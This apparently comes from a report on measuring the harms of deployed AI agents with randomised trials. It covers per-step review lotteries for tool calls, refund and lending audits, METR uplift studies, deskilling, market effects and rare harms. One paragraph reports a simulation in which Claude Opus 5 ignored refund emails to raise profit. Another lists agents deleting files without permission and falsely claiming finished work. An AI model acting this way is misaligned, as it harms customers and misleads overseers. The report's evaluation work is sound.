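A second ranking comes closer to measuring harm. The Arena Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. It records unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission, false claims to have finished work, and statements that wrongly attribute something to the user. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point.

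Even this index compares models only with each other, using failures found in the session's record. Since late October, the agent has been able to act in users' Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. If it emails a false accusation to someone's employer, the person accused gives no feedback and may never know that an agent was involved. An evaluator would have to follow up such people separately to measure the harm to them.

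The refund company could adapt Arena's design by adding a "staff, no agent" option to the lottery and tracking what happens to every customer. This ordinary randomised holdout would show whether the agent harms customers overall, but not which of its steps cause the harm or where a human check would prevent it.

### One draw per decision

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise individual steps. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, their software pauses it, records the proposal and flips a coin. On heads, a reviewer approves or replaces the call. On tails, the call goes ahead unreviewed. At the end, the researchers record whether the task succeeded.

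This design doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. Each option has a propensity of one half, so its importance weight at a single decision is 2, however long or unusual the agent's text is. The agent also continues in its real environment, so nobody has to simulate how that environment would respond to an action the agent never took.

The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens to the calls after it. Sawarni and colleagues write the effect as:

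b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

Here h is everything recorded up to the decision, 1 means review and 0 means direct execution. π is the rule for reviewing later calls.

Suppose each task involves two calls, and the success rate is 60% if neither call is reviewed and 80% if one or both are.

| Effect | What it compares | Value in the example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review now, coin flips later | Reviewing or not reviewing a call, while the lottery continues | 10 points | The coin flips |
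| Review now, none later | Reviewing or not reviewing a call, with no later reviews | 15 points | The coin flips and a correct model of how effects vary |
| Policy gain | Reviewing every call of a chosen kind or never reviewing | 20 points | The coin flips and a correct model of how effects vary |

Reviewing both calls raises success from 60% to 80%, so the policy gain is 20 points. If the lottery continues, tasks that skip the first review still have a half chance of a second, so 70% of them succeed and the first review adds only 10 points. The second review adds 20 points if there was no first one and nothing otherwise, which also averages 10. With no later reviews, the first review adds 20 points and the second still averages 10, so the average across the two is 15. Adding up the effects of separate reviews won't generally give the policy gain, because one review can make another unnecessary.

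An analyst can estimate the effect with later coin flips by comparing what happened after heads with what happened after tails. Sawarni and colleagues do this with a doubly robust estimator and the known propensities. Estimating any of the three effects also requires that reviewing one customer's task doesn't affect another's.

The other two effects are harder to estimate because few trajectories follow the rule of interest by chance. If a task has ten calls, only one trajectory in 1,024 will have no reviews at all. The researchers therefore fit a model of how much a review helps in different circumstances, such as after an earlier error, and use it to adjust every trajectory:

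value of rule π = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)]

Aₜ is 1 if the coin flip assigned a review at step t, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the rule would have assigned one. To estimate success under "never review", the formula subtracts the effect of each review that took place. In the example, tasks with two reviews succeed 80% of the time. Subtracting 20 percentage points for the first review and nothing for the second gives the correct answer, 60%.

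But the model has to reflect that a second review adds nothing after a first. If it left out earlier reviews, it would estimate that each review adds 10 points and that the success rate without review is 65%. An auditor should therefore ask which features of the history the model includes, and give most weight to results that don't depend on the model.

### Tests on a simulated shop and phone

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-5 nano, and had 16 tools for tasks such as looking up accounts and changing orders. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, acted as the reviewer. It could see the shop's policy and the conversation but could not search the database. It could approve a proposed tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The agent attempted each of 228 tasks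 ten times, giving 2,280 trajectories.

Reviews raised the success rate for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but the interval for the tool that changes payments included zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviews of read calls had almost no effect on average, although reviewing requests for account details seemed to help.

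The researchers then checked the policy gains directly by running 456 new episodes under each of nine rules. Each rule required review of every call of one kind and no others. All nine gains were positive by both methods, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval in eight cases. This is good evidence that the model was roughly right, but it would not catch small errors, because a success rate near 50% measured on 456 episodes is uncertain by about 4.6 percentage points either way. The direct tests needed 4,104 episodes for nine rules, while the 2,280 randomised trajectories can be used to evaluate those nine and others.

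A second benchmark simulates a phone with 33 tools for messages, contacts, reminders and similar tasks. Reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the wider group of time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). Averaging over a broad category can therefore hide which action most needs checking.

The timestamp result relies only on the coin flips, but it comes from one of 49 groups of calls that the researchers examined. If reviews did nothing, two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as candidates for a separate trial planned in advance. The intervals were also very wide for tools that the agent seldom used. This seriously limits the measurement of harm, since the most dangerous actions may be among the rarest.

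The benefits may be smaller for better agents. A strong reviewer can correct many of a weak agent's errors, but might add little to an agent as capable as itself. These results also come from a software reviewer. Human reviewers get tired, and may check less carefully when most proposals are fine.

### Sending some refusals to staff

The refund company could apply the same idea to refusals, the decisions most likely to hurt its customers. Suppose its agent handles 20,000 requests a month and proposes to refuse 3,000 of them. Before any refusal reaches a customer, the company randomly selects one in five, or 600, for staff to decide. The other 2,400 take effect.

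Staff should see the request and the evidence but not the agent's proposal, since the company wants to know what they would decide on their own. If they received only requests that the agent proposed to refuse, they would soon guess what it had proposed. The company can prevent this by mixing in some requests that the agent proposed to approve.

The main outcome is whether a valid request is still unpaid after 60 days, which leaves time for customers to complain and win. A panel that doesn't know who made each decision judges which requests were valid. The invented results are:

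| After 60 days | Agent's refusal took effect | Staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and paid | 120 (5%) | 126 (21%) |
| Valid but unpaid | 456 (19%) | 18 (3%) |
| Invalid but paid | 24 (1%) | 36 (6%) |
| Invalid and unpaid | 1,800 (75%) | 420 (70%) |
| Total | 2,400 | 600 |

If all 3,000 refusals took effect, about 570 customers a month would go without money they were owed, compared with about 90 if staff decided the same requests. The difference is 480 customers a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 540, but staff would pay about 150 more invalid claims.

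The design also narrows the range of possible values for the fraction harmed. By the limits given earlier, and ignoring sampling error, between 16% and 19% of the customers whom the agent would refuse go unpaid because of its refusal. The range is narrow because staff leave so few valid requests unpaid. The company can then split the results by the reason for refusal. If most of the harm comes from refusals for missing receipts, it could send those refusals to staff permanently and let the agent handle the rest.

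A customer may ask again after a refusal. If the company made a new random draw at each refusal, someone who asked three times would have a 49% chance of reaching staff, and many customers in the comparison group would eventually get a human decision. It is simpler to draw once per customer, at the first proposed refusal, and apply the result to any later ones. Comparing the two groups then gives the policy gain directly, without a model of how the effects vary. With this design, however, the company cannot learn whether a review helps more at the first refusal or the third.

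### Harm that never becomes a proposed action

The lottery covers only what happens after the agent proposes a refusal. If the agent's questions are so tiresome that 500 customers abandon their requests, those customers never enter the lottery. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the conversation before the proposed refusal, because both groups had that conversation with the agent.

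An agent may also refuse a request by ignoring it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which models run competing businesses. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 gave its customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came out ahead. At one point Opus 5 decided to leave refund emails unanswered because replying would cost money and use tokens, and it saw no clear penalty for silence. Ignoring an email involves no tool call, so a lottery over tool calls would not include it, and the unpaid refunds would make the agent look better by raising the firm's profit.

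The company can catch some of this by treating any request that goes unanswered for two days, or any chat that ends without a refund, as a proposed refusal. Sawarni and colleagues suggest using a language model to detect decisions that have no fixed form, though someone would first have to check how reliable it is.

To include everything the agent does, the company has to assign some customers to staff from the start. This uses staff time less efficiently for studying refusals, because the agent would have refused only about 90 of 600 requests drawn at random. But the comparison would also cover customers who gave up and those the agent paid correctly but slowly. A company could reasonably split its staff time between the two lotteries. Either way, reviews take staff away from other customers, who may then wait longer.

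### Irreversible actions, late outcomes and new versions

Randomly assigning an agent's actions to review or direct execution is acceptable only if direct execution is itself acceptable. The company can correct a wrongful refusal, and should pay the 456 valid requests in the example once the 60 days are over, though paying late won't undo a missed rent payment. It can't undo the deletion of a database or the disclosure of someone's address in a message. *CIVeX* (2026), which studies how to check an agent's actions before they take effect, gives language models a similar rule. They may experiment only when existing data can't identify the action's effect and a reversible randomised trial is admissible. If no safe path exists, they must abstain.

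A reviewer should see every irreversible action the agent proposes. The company then learns how often the reviewer stops the agent, but not how many of the stopped actions would have done damage. The data contain no unreviewed actions for comparison (a lack of overlap), so the company has to judge the harm from the proposals themselves.

A company may also replace a model before the outcomes of its decisions are known. The benchmark tasks have a result as soon as the conversation ends, but the refund company waits 60 days for one, and customers who lose trust may take a year to leave. GPT-6 Sol joined Agent Arena on 25 September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol joined a week later. A company that upgraded that quickly would always be reading results for a model it had already replaced.

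Running the lottery permanently helps, provided the company records the model version with every draw. The company can also use an early signal, such as how often staff approve requests the agent would have refused. In the example, staff approve roughly a quarter, and the company knows this within days. With 600 reviews a month, a version in use for two weeks would receive about 280 reviews, enough to estimate the approval rate to within about five percentage points. A sudden rise after an upgrade would justify sending more refusals to staff immediately.

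Before relying on the early signal, the company should check whether earlier versions with higher approval rates left more valid requests unpaid after 60 days. An upgrade could also change this relationship. If a new version writes refusals so persuasive that customers stop complaining, more valid requests will stay unpaid even though staff disagree with the agent no more often than before.

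## Why a comparison without AI is hard to keep

To find out whether an agent does more harm than staff would, a company needs some cases that staff handle without the agent. This comparison group gets harder to maintain as people come to rely on AI. "Without AI" also needs a definition. In an interview with Paskov and colleagues, one expert pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI assistants arrived, so any comparison group has some technology. The definition of the estimand should therefore list the tools that the comparison group may use.

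### People who refuse to work without AI

Experiments by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how a comparison group can become hard to keep. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment began that August with 57 programmers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, the ten programmers who had taken part before took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

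METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals.

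Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on six of them and six hours on each of the other four, so it would save 30% of her time overall. If she submits the first six and only one of the other four, the experiment will show a saving of 12 hours out of 70, or 17%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. That conclusion assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. Programmers in the early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. They may still have ranked their tasks correctly, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but the size of the bias is unknown.

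Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when the lottery ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

A deployer can avoid part of this problem. METR's programmers chose which tasks to submit, but the refund company can include every request in its lottery and count each one in its assigned group. Staff might still use AI on their own phones for cases in the comparison group. If 30% of those cases get the same help as the AI group's, a true difference of ten points will appear as about seven.

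The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest blocking AI websites, rewarding compliance, and letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers could then exclude those participants' data. But excluding this data undoes the random assignment, because people may have turned to AI for their hardest cases. It is safer to keep the data and use the admissions to estimate how much the difference between the groups has shrunk.

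### Substitutes for the missing group

METR's February report lists six other ways to study AI's effect on programmers.

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Higher cost, and little evidence about long projects |
| Random assignment of people instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |
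| A fixed task for everyone | Nobody chooses the task | The task may not resemble real work |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People misjudge how they would do without AI |
| Records of ordinary use | Large amounts of data | People choose when to use AI |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human comparison group | No direct measure of the effect on people's work |

METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. Nobody could refuse to work without AI, because the method didn't require it, but the comparison is therefore a model's guess rather than an observed outcome.

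In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work with AI were between 1.4 and 2 times its value without AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that earlier participants had overestimated AI's benefits.

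The survey also suggests why a comparison group can be expensive, since the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and proposes a future survey in which respondents would, with some probability, actually lose AI for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access could serve as a comparison group.

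METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied a whole company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Without a comparison group, that estimate depends heavily on judgement, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

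The most recent study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), returns to random assignment. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, which removed the main reason to refuse, but the study can't show how either model compares with working without AI.

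Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from everyone. *AIDev* (2026) cites an estimate that a temporary regional restriction on language models reduced software developers' productivity by 6.4%. Developers couldn't opt out of the restriction, although some may have found ways around it. A deployer could study an outage in the same way if heavy demand did not cause the outage.

### Staff who have lost practice

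Workers who lose an AI tool may do worse than workers who never had one (the skilling effect described earlier). Suppose the refund staff failed on 12.5% of requests before the AI arrived. Three years later, the AI fails on 13%, and a random group of staff working without it fails on 15% because they are out of practice.

| Question | Comparison | Effect of the AI on failures |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if the company switched the AI off today? | 13% with AI, 15% without | 2 points fewer |
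| What would have happened if the AI had never come? | 13% with AI, 12.5% without | 0.5 points more |

The first comparison helps the company decide whether to keep the AI. The second shows whether introducing it harmed customers, and is more useful to another company that has yet to adopt one. A holdout that starts today measures only the first. If staff keep losing skill, the AI will look better each year without improving. (The figure for the second question also assumes that staff performance and the mix of requests would have stayed the same.)

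The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues examined how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in colonoscopies without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

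This is a before-and-after comparison, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain the fall. The interval matches what the standard formula gives for 1,443 independent procedures, so it understates the uncertainty if some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that an earlier randomised trial found no detection benefit from the same class of AI, which complicates the idea that doctors had come to depend on the AI.

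*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes aviation as the best-established example of automation weakening skills. Pilots' manual skills remain largely intact, but they become less able to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same applies to refund staff, they might still process an ordinary request well but miss an AI agent's unusual mistake.

Randomised studies of learning also give mixed results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment in which almost 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised with or without a tutor based on GPT-4. Pupils who could use the tutor freely got practice grades 48% higher than the control group, but did 17% worse in an exam taken without the tutor. In another study, 52 programmers learned a new software library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.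 Because both studies involved people learning something new, they show that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but they don't show that experienced staff lose one.

By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI on a task made people worse at follow-up questions without it. Less educated participants did slightly better. The test came immediately after the task, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. *When AI performs, what remains?* also cites evidence that customer-support workers kept part of their productivity gains during AI outages. Whether staff get worse probably depends on whether the AI teaches them or takes over the work they would have learned from.

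Suddenly withdrawing the AI can also lower performance because people are annoyed or have to readjust. The refund company should therefore keep the comparison going for several months and report failures by week. If the staff's failure rate drops from 15% to 13% as they regain practice, the first week's result will overstate their long-term failure rate without the AI.

The company has to act before launch to learn what would have happened if it had never introduced the AI. It can record how well staff perform and randomly choose a group who will not get the system. Once everyone has used AI for years, random selection can no longer produce a group that has never used it.

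### Gains that come at other people's expense

When people compete, giving an agent to some of them can change the results for everyone else. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs in each of several towns, and a company offers an agent that writes better applications.

| Who has the agent | Users who get a job | Non-users who get a job | All applicants who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% |
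| Half the applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 50% |

Suppose a town has a fixed number of jobs, and an AI agent raises its users' chance of getting one by ten percentage points while lowering non-users' chance by ten. A trial that randomises applicants within the town will measure a benefit of 20 points. That benefit is real for a single applicant, but applicants as a whole gain nothing, even if everyone has the agent, because there are no extra jobs.

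A trial can also understate harm. Suppose landlords in a city charge $1,000 a month, and half of them start using an agent to set rents. They raise their rents to $1,060, and the other half respond by raising theirs to $1,040. Comparing the two groups suggests that the agent adds $20 to the rent, although tenants now pay $50 more on average.

The remedy is to randomise whole markets. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect each other. For the job agent, a lottery could decide whether a town's applicants are offered it, with none offered it in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. Comparing towns where everyone is offered the agent with towns where nobody is gives the total effect. Comparing non-users in the towns where half are offered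 it with applicants in the towns without it shows the ten-point loss to people who never used it.

Comparing job markets with and without AI requires many markets. Suppose the share of applicants who find jobs normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Detecting a five-point effect then takes about 16 towns in each group, and detecting a two-point effect takes about 98. Adding applicants in the same towns would barely help. The towns also have to be far enough apart that few people apply for jobs in more than one.

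A lender active in one city can measure how its model affects its own applicants, but not what happens when every lender there adopts a similar model. A large platform or a government could run a trial to measure this wider effect, but most single deployers could not.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose one case in 100,000 ends in disaster without AI, and a deployer wants to know whether its agent doubles that rate. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it needs:

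n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million cases in each group

Even if the refund company divided its 20,000 monthly requests equally between staff and the agent, this would take almost 20 years.

A record with no disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. Zero disasters in 3,000 cases therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1%, a hundred times the rate in this example. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases with no disasters.

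If a company limits the comparison to dangerous cases, it can use the agent for everything else in the meantime. Suppose 1% of cases carry 80% of the risk and have a disaster rate of 80 in 100,000. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 29,000 dangerous cases per group. But it takes 2.9 million requests to produce that many, so the wait is no shorter than if the company compared all cases. Companies that use similar agents could shorten it by pooling their results.

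The usual alternative is to study an intermediate outcome, a more common event that comes before the harm. Suppose either staff or an AI agent can prepare a company's payments, and a reviewer checks each one before the money is sent.

| | Staff prepare payments | Agent prepares payments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the wrong recipient | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer misses | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
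| Payments that go to the wrong person | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Wrong drafts are common enough to study, since detecting a doubling from 1 in 500 takes only about 11,700 payments per group. But counting them would make the agent look safer when it doubles the harm. The agent produces half as many wrong drafts, but they look more convincing, so the reviewer misses more of them.

The company can protect itself by measuring both steps. It could add known errors to the reviewer's queue, some typical of staff and some typical of the agent, and block those payments after the review. About 860 planted errors of each kind would be enough to detect a difference between miss rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, so the company should copy them from past mistakes, including any it discovered only after paying.

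Medical studies often measure something several steps removed from the outcome that matters. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, measures how often doctors find at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This stands in for finding adenomas, which stands in for preventing cancer. Higher adenoma detection is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths, but software could raise the detection rate without much benefit if most of the extra growths it finds would have stayed harmless.

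### Work that nobody did before

Some agent tasks have no earlier human version, because nobody would have spent the time on them. A comparison with how long a person would have taken can then greatly exaggerate the benefit. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) separates three measures of the productivity gain and shows that, under some simplifying assumptions:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

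Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones she chooses when she has it. In one of METR's examples, a software engineer works eight hours a day. Writing a document takes her one hour, and AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The value of her work is √(documents × code changes), so she does best by spending half her day on each, with or without AI. She produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

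| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8 | 67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) = 4, compared with √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 | 124% |
| New tasks | The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours instead of 8 | 200% |

Measured time savings overstate the real gain most for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quicker. Suppose a report would take ten hours without AI and takes one hour with it, and a manager who never ordered such reports now orders 20. Measured on these new tasks, AI has saved 180 hours. But the manager didn't think a report was worth ten hours of work, so the real gain is smaller and could be close to zero. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about AI-written software. Some of the code would have cost too much to write without AI, so the time a person would have needed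 overstates the gain.

METR's ranking assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Programmers have badly misjudged how much AI helps them, so the ranking may not always hold.

The same mistake can make a harmful agent look safe. Suppose a company used to ignore unpaid bills under $20 because chasing them cost more than it recovered. It now has an agent that writes to 50,000 of these customers, 500 of whom don't owe anything. The right baseline is no letters, because staff would not have written any, so the agent caused all 500 wrongful demands. But staff would have made twice as many mistakes if they had written the same letters, so a comparison of error rates would suggest that the agent prevented 500 wrongful demands.

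The company can measure the wider effect by leaving a random share of these customers alone, then comparing complaints, missed rent payments and lost business between the two groups. This comparison without AI is easy to keep because no staff have to give up a tool or do extra work.

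## Judging a deployer's claim

Suppose a deployer tells an auditor, "Our system harms no one compared with the old process." No trial can establish that no one is harmed, because a trial measures averages and gives only a range for the fraction harmed. The auditor can use six questions to judge how much of the rest of the claim the evidence supports.

| Question | What answers it | Sign of trouble |
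|---|---|---|
| Which baseline? | The written estimand, and records of the old process from the same months | The comparison figure comes from an earlier year |
| Which cases did the analysis exclude? | A count of cases from first contact to final analysis, with a reason for each loss | One group lost a larger share of its cases than the other |
| How did the deployer assign cases? | The lottery or routing code, and each case's original assignment | Staff could move cases, or the group sizes don't match the plan |
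| Which outcomes are missing? | An outcome file with a row for every case, including refusals | The analyst counted blanks as good outcomes |
| How wide is the interval? | The estimate with its 95% interval, and the smallest harm that would matter | The deployer reports "no significant difference" as "no difference" |
| Who could have stopped or reshaped the study? | The dated plan and its revisions, meeting minutes, and the contract with the model's developer | The plan lists outcomes that the final report leaves out |

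The order matters, because there is little point in calculating an interval around a comparison of the wrong groups.

Faults of this kind are common. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 studies of language models, 15 of them randomised trials. The practitioners described comparison groups that could easily use AI anyway, models that changed during a study, and participants who inevitably knew whether they had the AI. One expert said developers' published summaries often made it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Another complained that people mistake how well users do with an AI today for how well they will do after a few years of practice.

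### A lender's claim, question by question

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to interview applicants for small loans and decide who gets one. The lender reports that 9% of the agent's applicants fell behind on a debt to any creditor within six months, compared with 12% before, when loan officers decided, and concludes that the agent harms no one. The invented figures below show how the three-point advantage changes as an auditor asks the first five questions.

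| Stage of the audit | Agent: applicants in arrears | Officers: applicants in arrears | Difference with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's report | 9.0% | 12.0% | 3.0 points fewer |
| Baseline from the same months | 9.0% | 10.8% | 1.8 points fewer |
| People who gave up added | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 points fewer |
| Everyone in their original group | 10.5% | 10.25% | 0.25 points more |
| Allowance for missing outcomes | 10.5% to 12.3% | 10.25% to 11.45% | 0.25 to 0.85 points more |
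| Allowance for chance as well | – | – | 0.8 fewer to 2.0 more |

**Baseline.** The 12% arrears rate comes from people who applied in 2025. In spring 2026, when the agent was in use, officers were still deciding some applications, and 10.8% of those applicants fell into arrears. More than a third of the claimed advantage came from comparing different years.

**Exclusions.** The lender analysed only completed applications, but 600 people gave up while dealing with the agent and 300 while dealing with an officer. In both cases 15% later fell into arrears. Kelly and colleagues give 33 guidelines for AI trials, which can serve as an audit checklist. They ask researchers to report how many people each exclusion removed and why, and to repeat the analysis with those people included. They also treat uneven dropout as a possible sign of harm, which seems right here because the agent may be driving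 away people who needed a loan.

The lender says it assigned 12,000 applicants by coin flip, but its figures show 5,400 people with the agent and 6,600 with officers. A fair coin would put each group within about 110 of 6,000 people 95% of the time. The assignment log shows that the coin flips did give each group 6,000. Supervisors then moved 600 of the agent's hardest cases to officers, and 18% of those people fell into arrears. An intention-to-treat analysis must count them in the agent's group, which removes the rest of the agent's advantage.

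**Missing outcomes.** The lender counted 360 people in the agent's group and 240 in the officers' group as free of arrears even though the credit bureau had no file on them. More people lacked files in the agent's group because a loan creates a file, and the agent refused more of the people who didn't already have one. If between 0% and 30% of the people without files were in arrears, at the same rate in both groups, the arrears rate was 0.25 to 0.85 percentage points higher in the agent's group. Without any assumption about these people, the rate in the agent's group could be anywhere from 3.75 points lower to 6.25 points higher than in the officers' group.

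**Interval.** Allowing for chance as well, the agent could have done anything from reducing arrears by 0.8 points to raising them by 2. This is quite precise for the field. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If researchers split 110 people evenly into two groups and about 20% fail at a task, the interval extends roughly 15 points either side of the estimate.

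Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to require a p-value below 0.005 before announcing a new effect of AI. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. This stricter threshold reduces false claims of benefit, but it also makes it easier for a deployer to report that it found no significant harm. An auditor checking a claim of safety should therefore look at the harmful end of the confidence interval.

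The agent could have pushed up to 10.5% of applicants into arrears while keeping almost as many others out of it. This follows from the limits given earlier for the fraction harmed, if we count the people without files as the lender did.

**Control of the study.** The lender's plan, dated February 2026, lists the approval rate as the main outcome, but the final report omits it. Minutes show that the product team dropped it in May after seeing early results. The auditor finds that 45% of the agent's group got a loan, compared with 50% of the officers' group, a difference of 5 points (95% interval 3.2 to 6.8). So the agent denied at least 3% of applicants, and probably at least 5%, a loan that the officers would have approved. Some of them may be better off without the debt, but the South African trial gives reason to doubt that all of them are, and the lender didn't investigate this.

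The model's developer can also influence what readers learn. One of the experts interviewed noted that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that whether researchers can get such terms depends on how much they rely on the developer. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to name who had authority over each study's design, analysis and publication, and to declare free access to a model as support from its developer.

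The lender could still defend a claim such as: "Among people who applied between March and May 2026, using the agent instead of loan officers changed the share in arrears six months later by somewhere between a fall of 0.8 percentage points and a rise of 2, assuming at most 30% of the people without credit files were in arrears. It lowered the approval rate by about 5 percentage points. We don't know what happened to the people we refused." This claim rules out a large rise in arrears and gives the lender reason to look next at the people it refuses and those who give up.

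### What an outside auditor needs

The auditor could correct the lender's figures only because the lender had stored each applicant's original assignment. If the probability of assignment had varied, for example between small and large loans, the auditor would also have needed the logged probability for each applicant.

Version history matters because a model can change without notice. One practitioner found that the same model had begun refusing many more requests, and could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone in a trial gets an update at once, the comparison between groups is still valid, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If the developer replaced the lender's model after nine of the trial's twelve weeks, only about 1,500 applicants in each group would have applied after the change, so the interval for the current version would extend about 2.2 points either side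 of the estimate. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Without that guarantee, a deployer can run the same stored applications through the agent every week and watch for sudden changes in its decisions.

Third, an auditor needs the power to order a holdout when an agent already decides every case. The auditor could then have the lender send a random share of next quarter's applications to loan officers, under a plan that the product team can't alter.

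Auditors often have much less access than this.

| What the auditor can get | What it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's report | Checking for a stated baseline, counts of exclusions and an interval | Whether the figures are right |
| The plan and case records from a lottery | Recalculating the result by original assignment, with bounds for missing outcomes | Effects of later versions |
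| Case records without a lottery | Comparing similar cases, with a sensitivity analysis | Unrecorded reasons for who got the AI |
| Stored applications and access to the agent | Finding applications that the agent refuses and officers approved | How live applicants would have replied, and how refusal affected them |

Kelly and colleagues rank studies by how far outsiders can check them. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code. An independent party next confirms that the material is complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the highest level, others repeat the analysis, try different reasonable methods, or collect new data. They cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. An auditor should therefore try several reasonable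 analyses and expect the size of the effect to vary. (Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.)

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the three main sets of rules that might apply to such a lender requires a comparison with not using AI. None prohibits random assignment, although US equal-credit law restricts how a lender can set the odds of assignment.

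| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Comparison with no AI required? | Obstacle to random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | In practice, starts in December 2027 for credit and hiring systems | No | None for withholding a system already in use |
| US equal-credit rules | Amended version in force since July 2026, under challenge in court | No | The odds can't depend on race, sex or other protected traits |
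| US bank guidance on model risk | Issued in April 2026, not binding | No | None |

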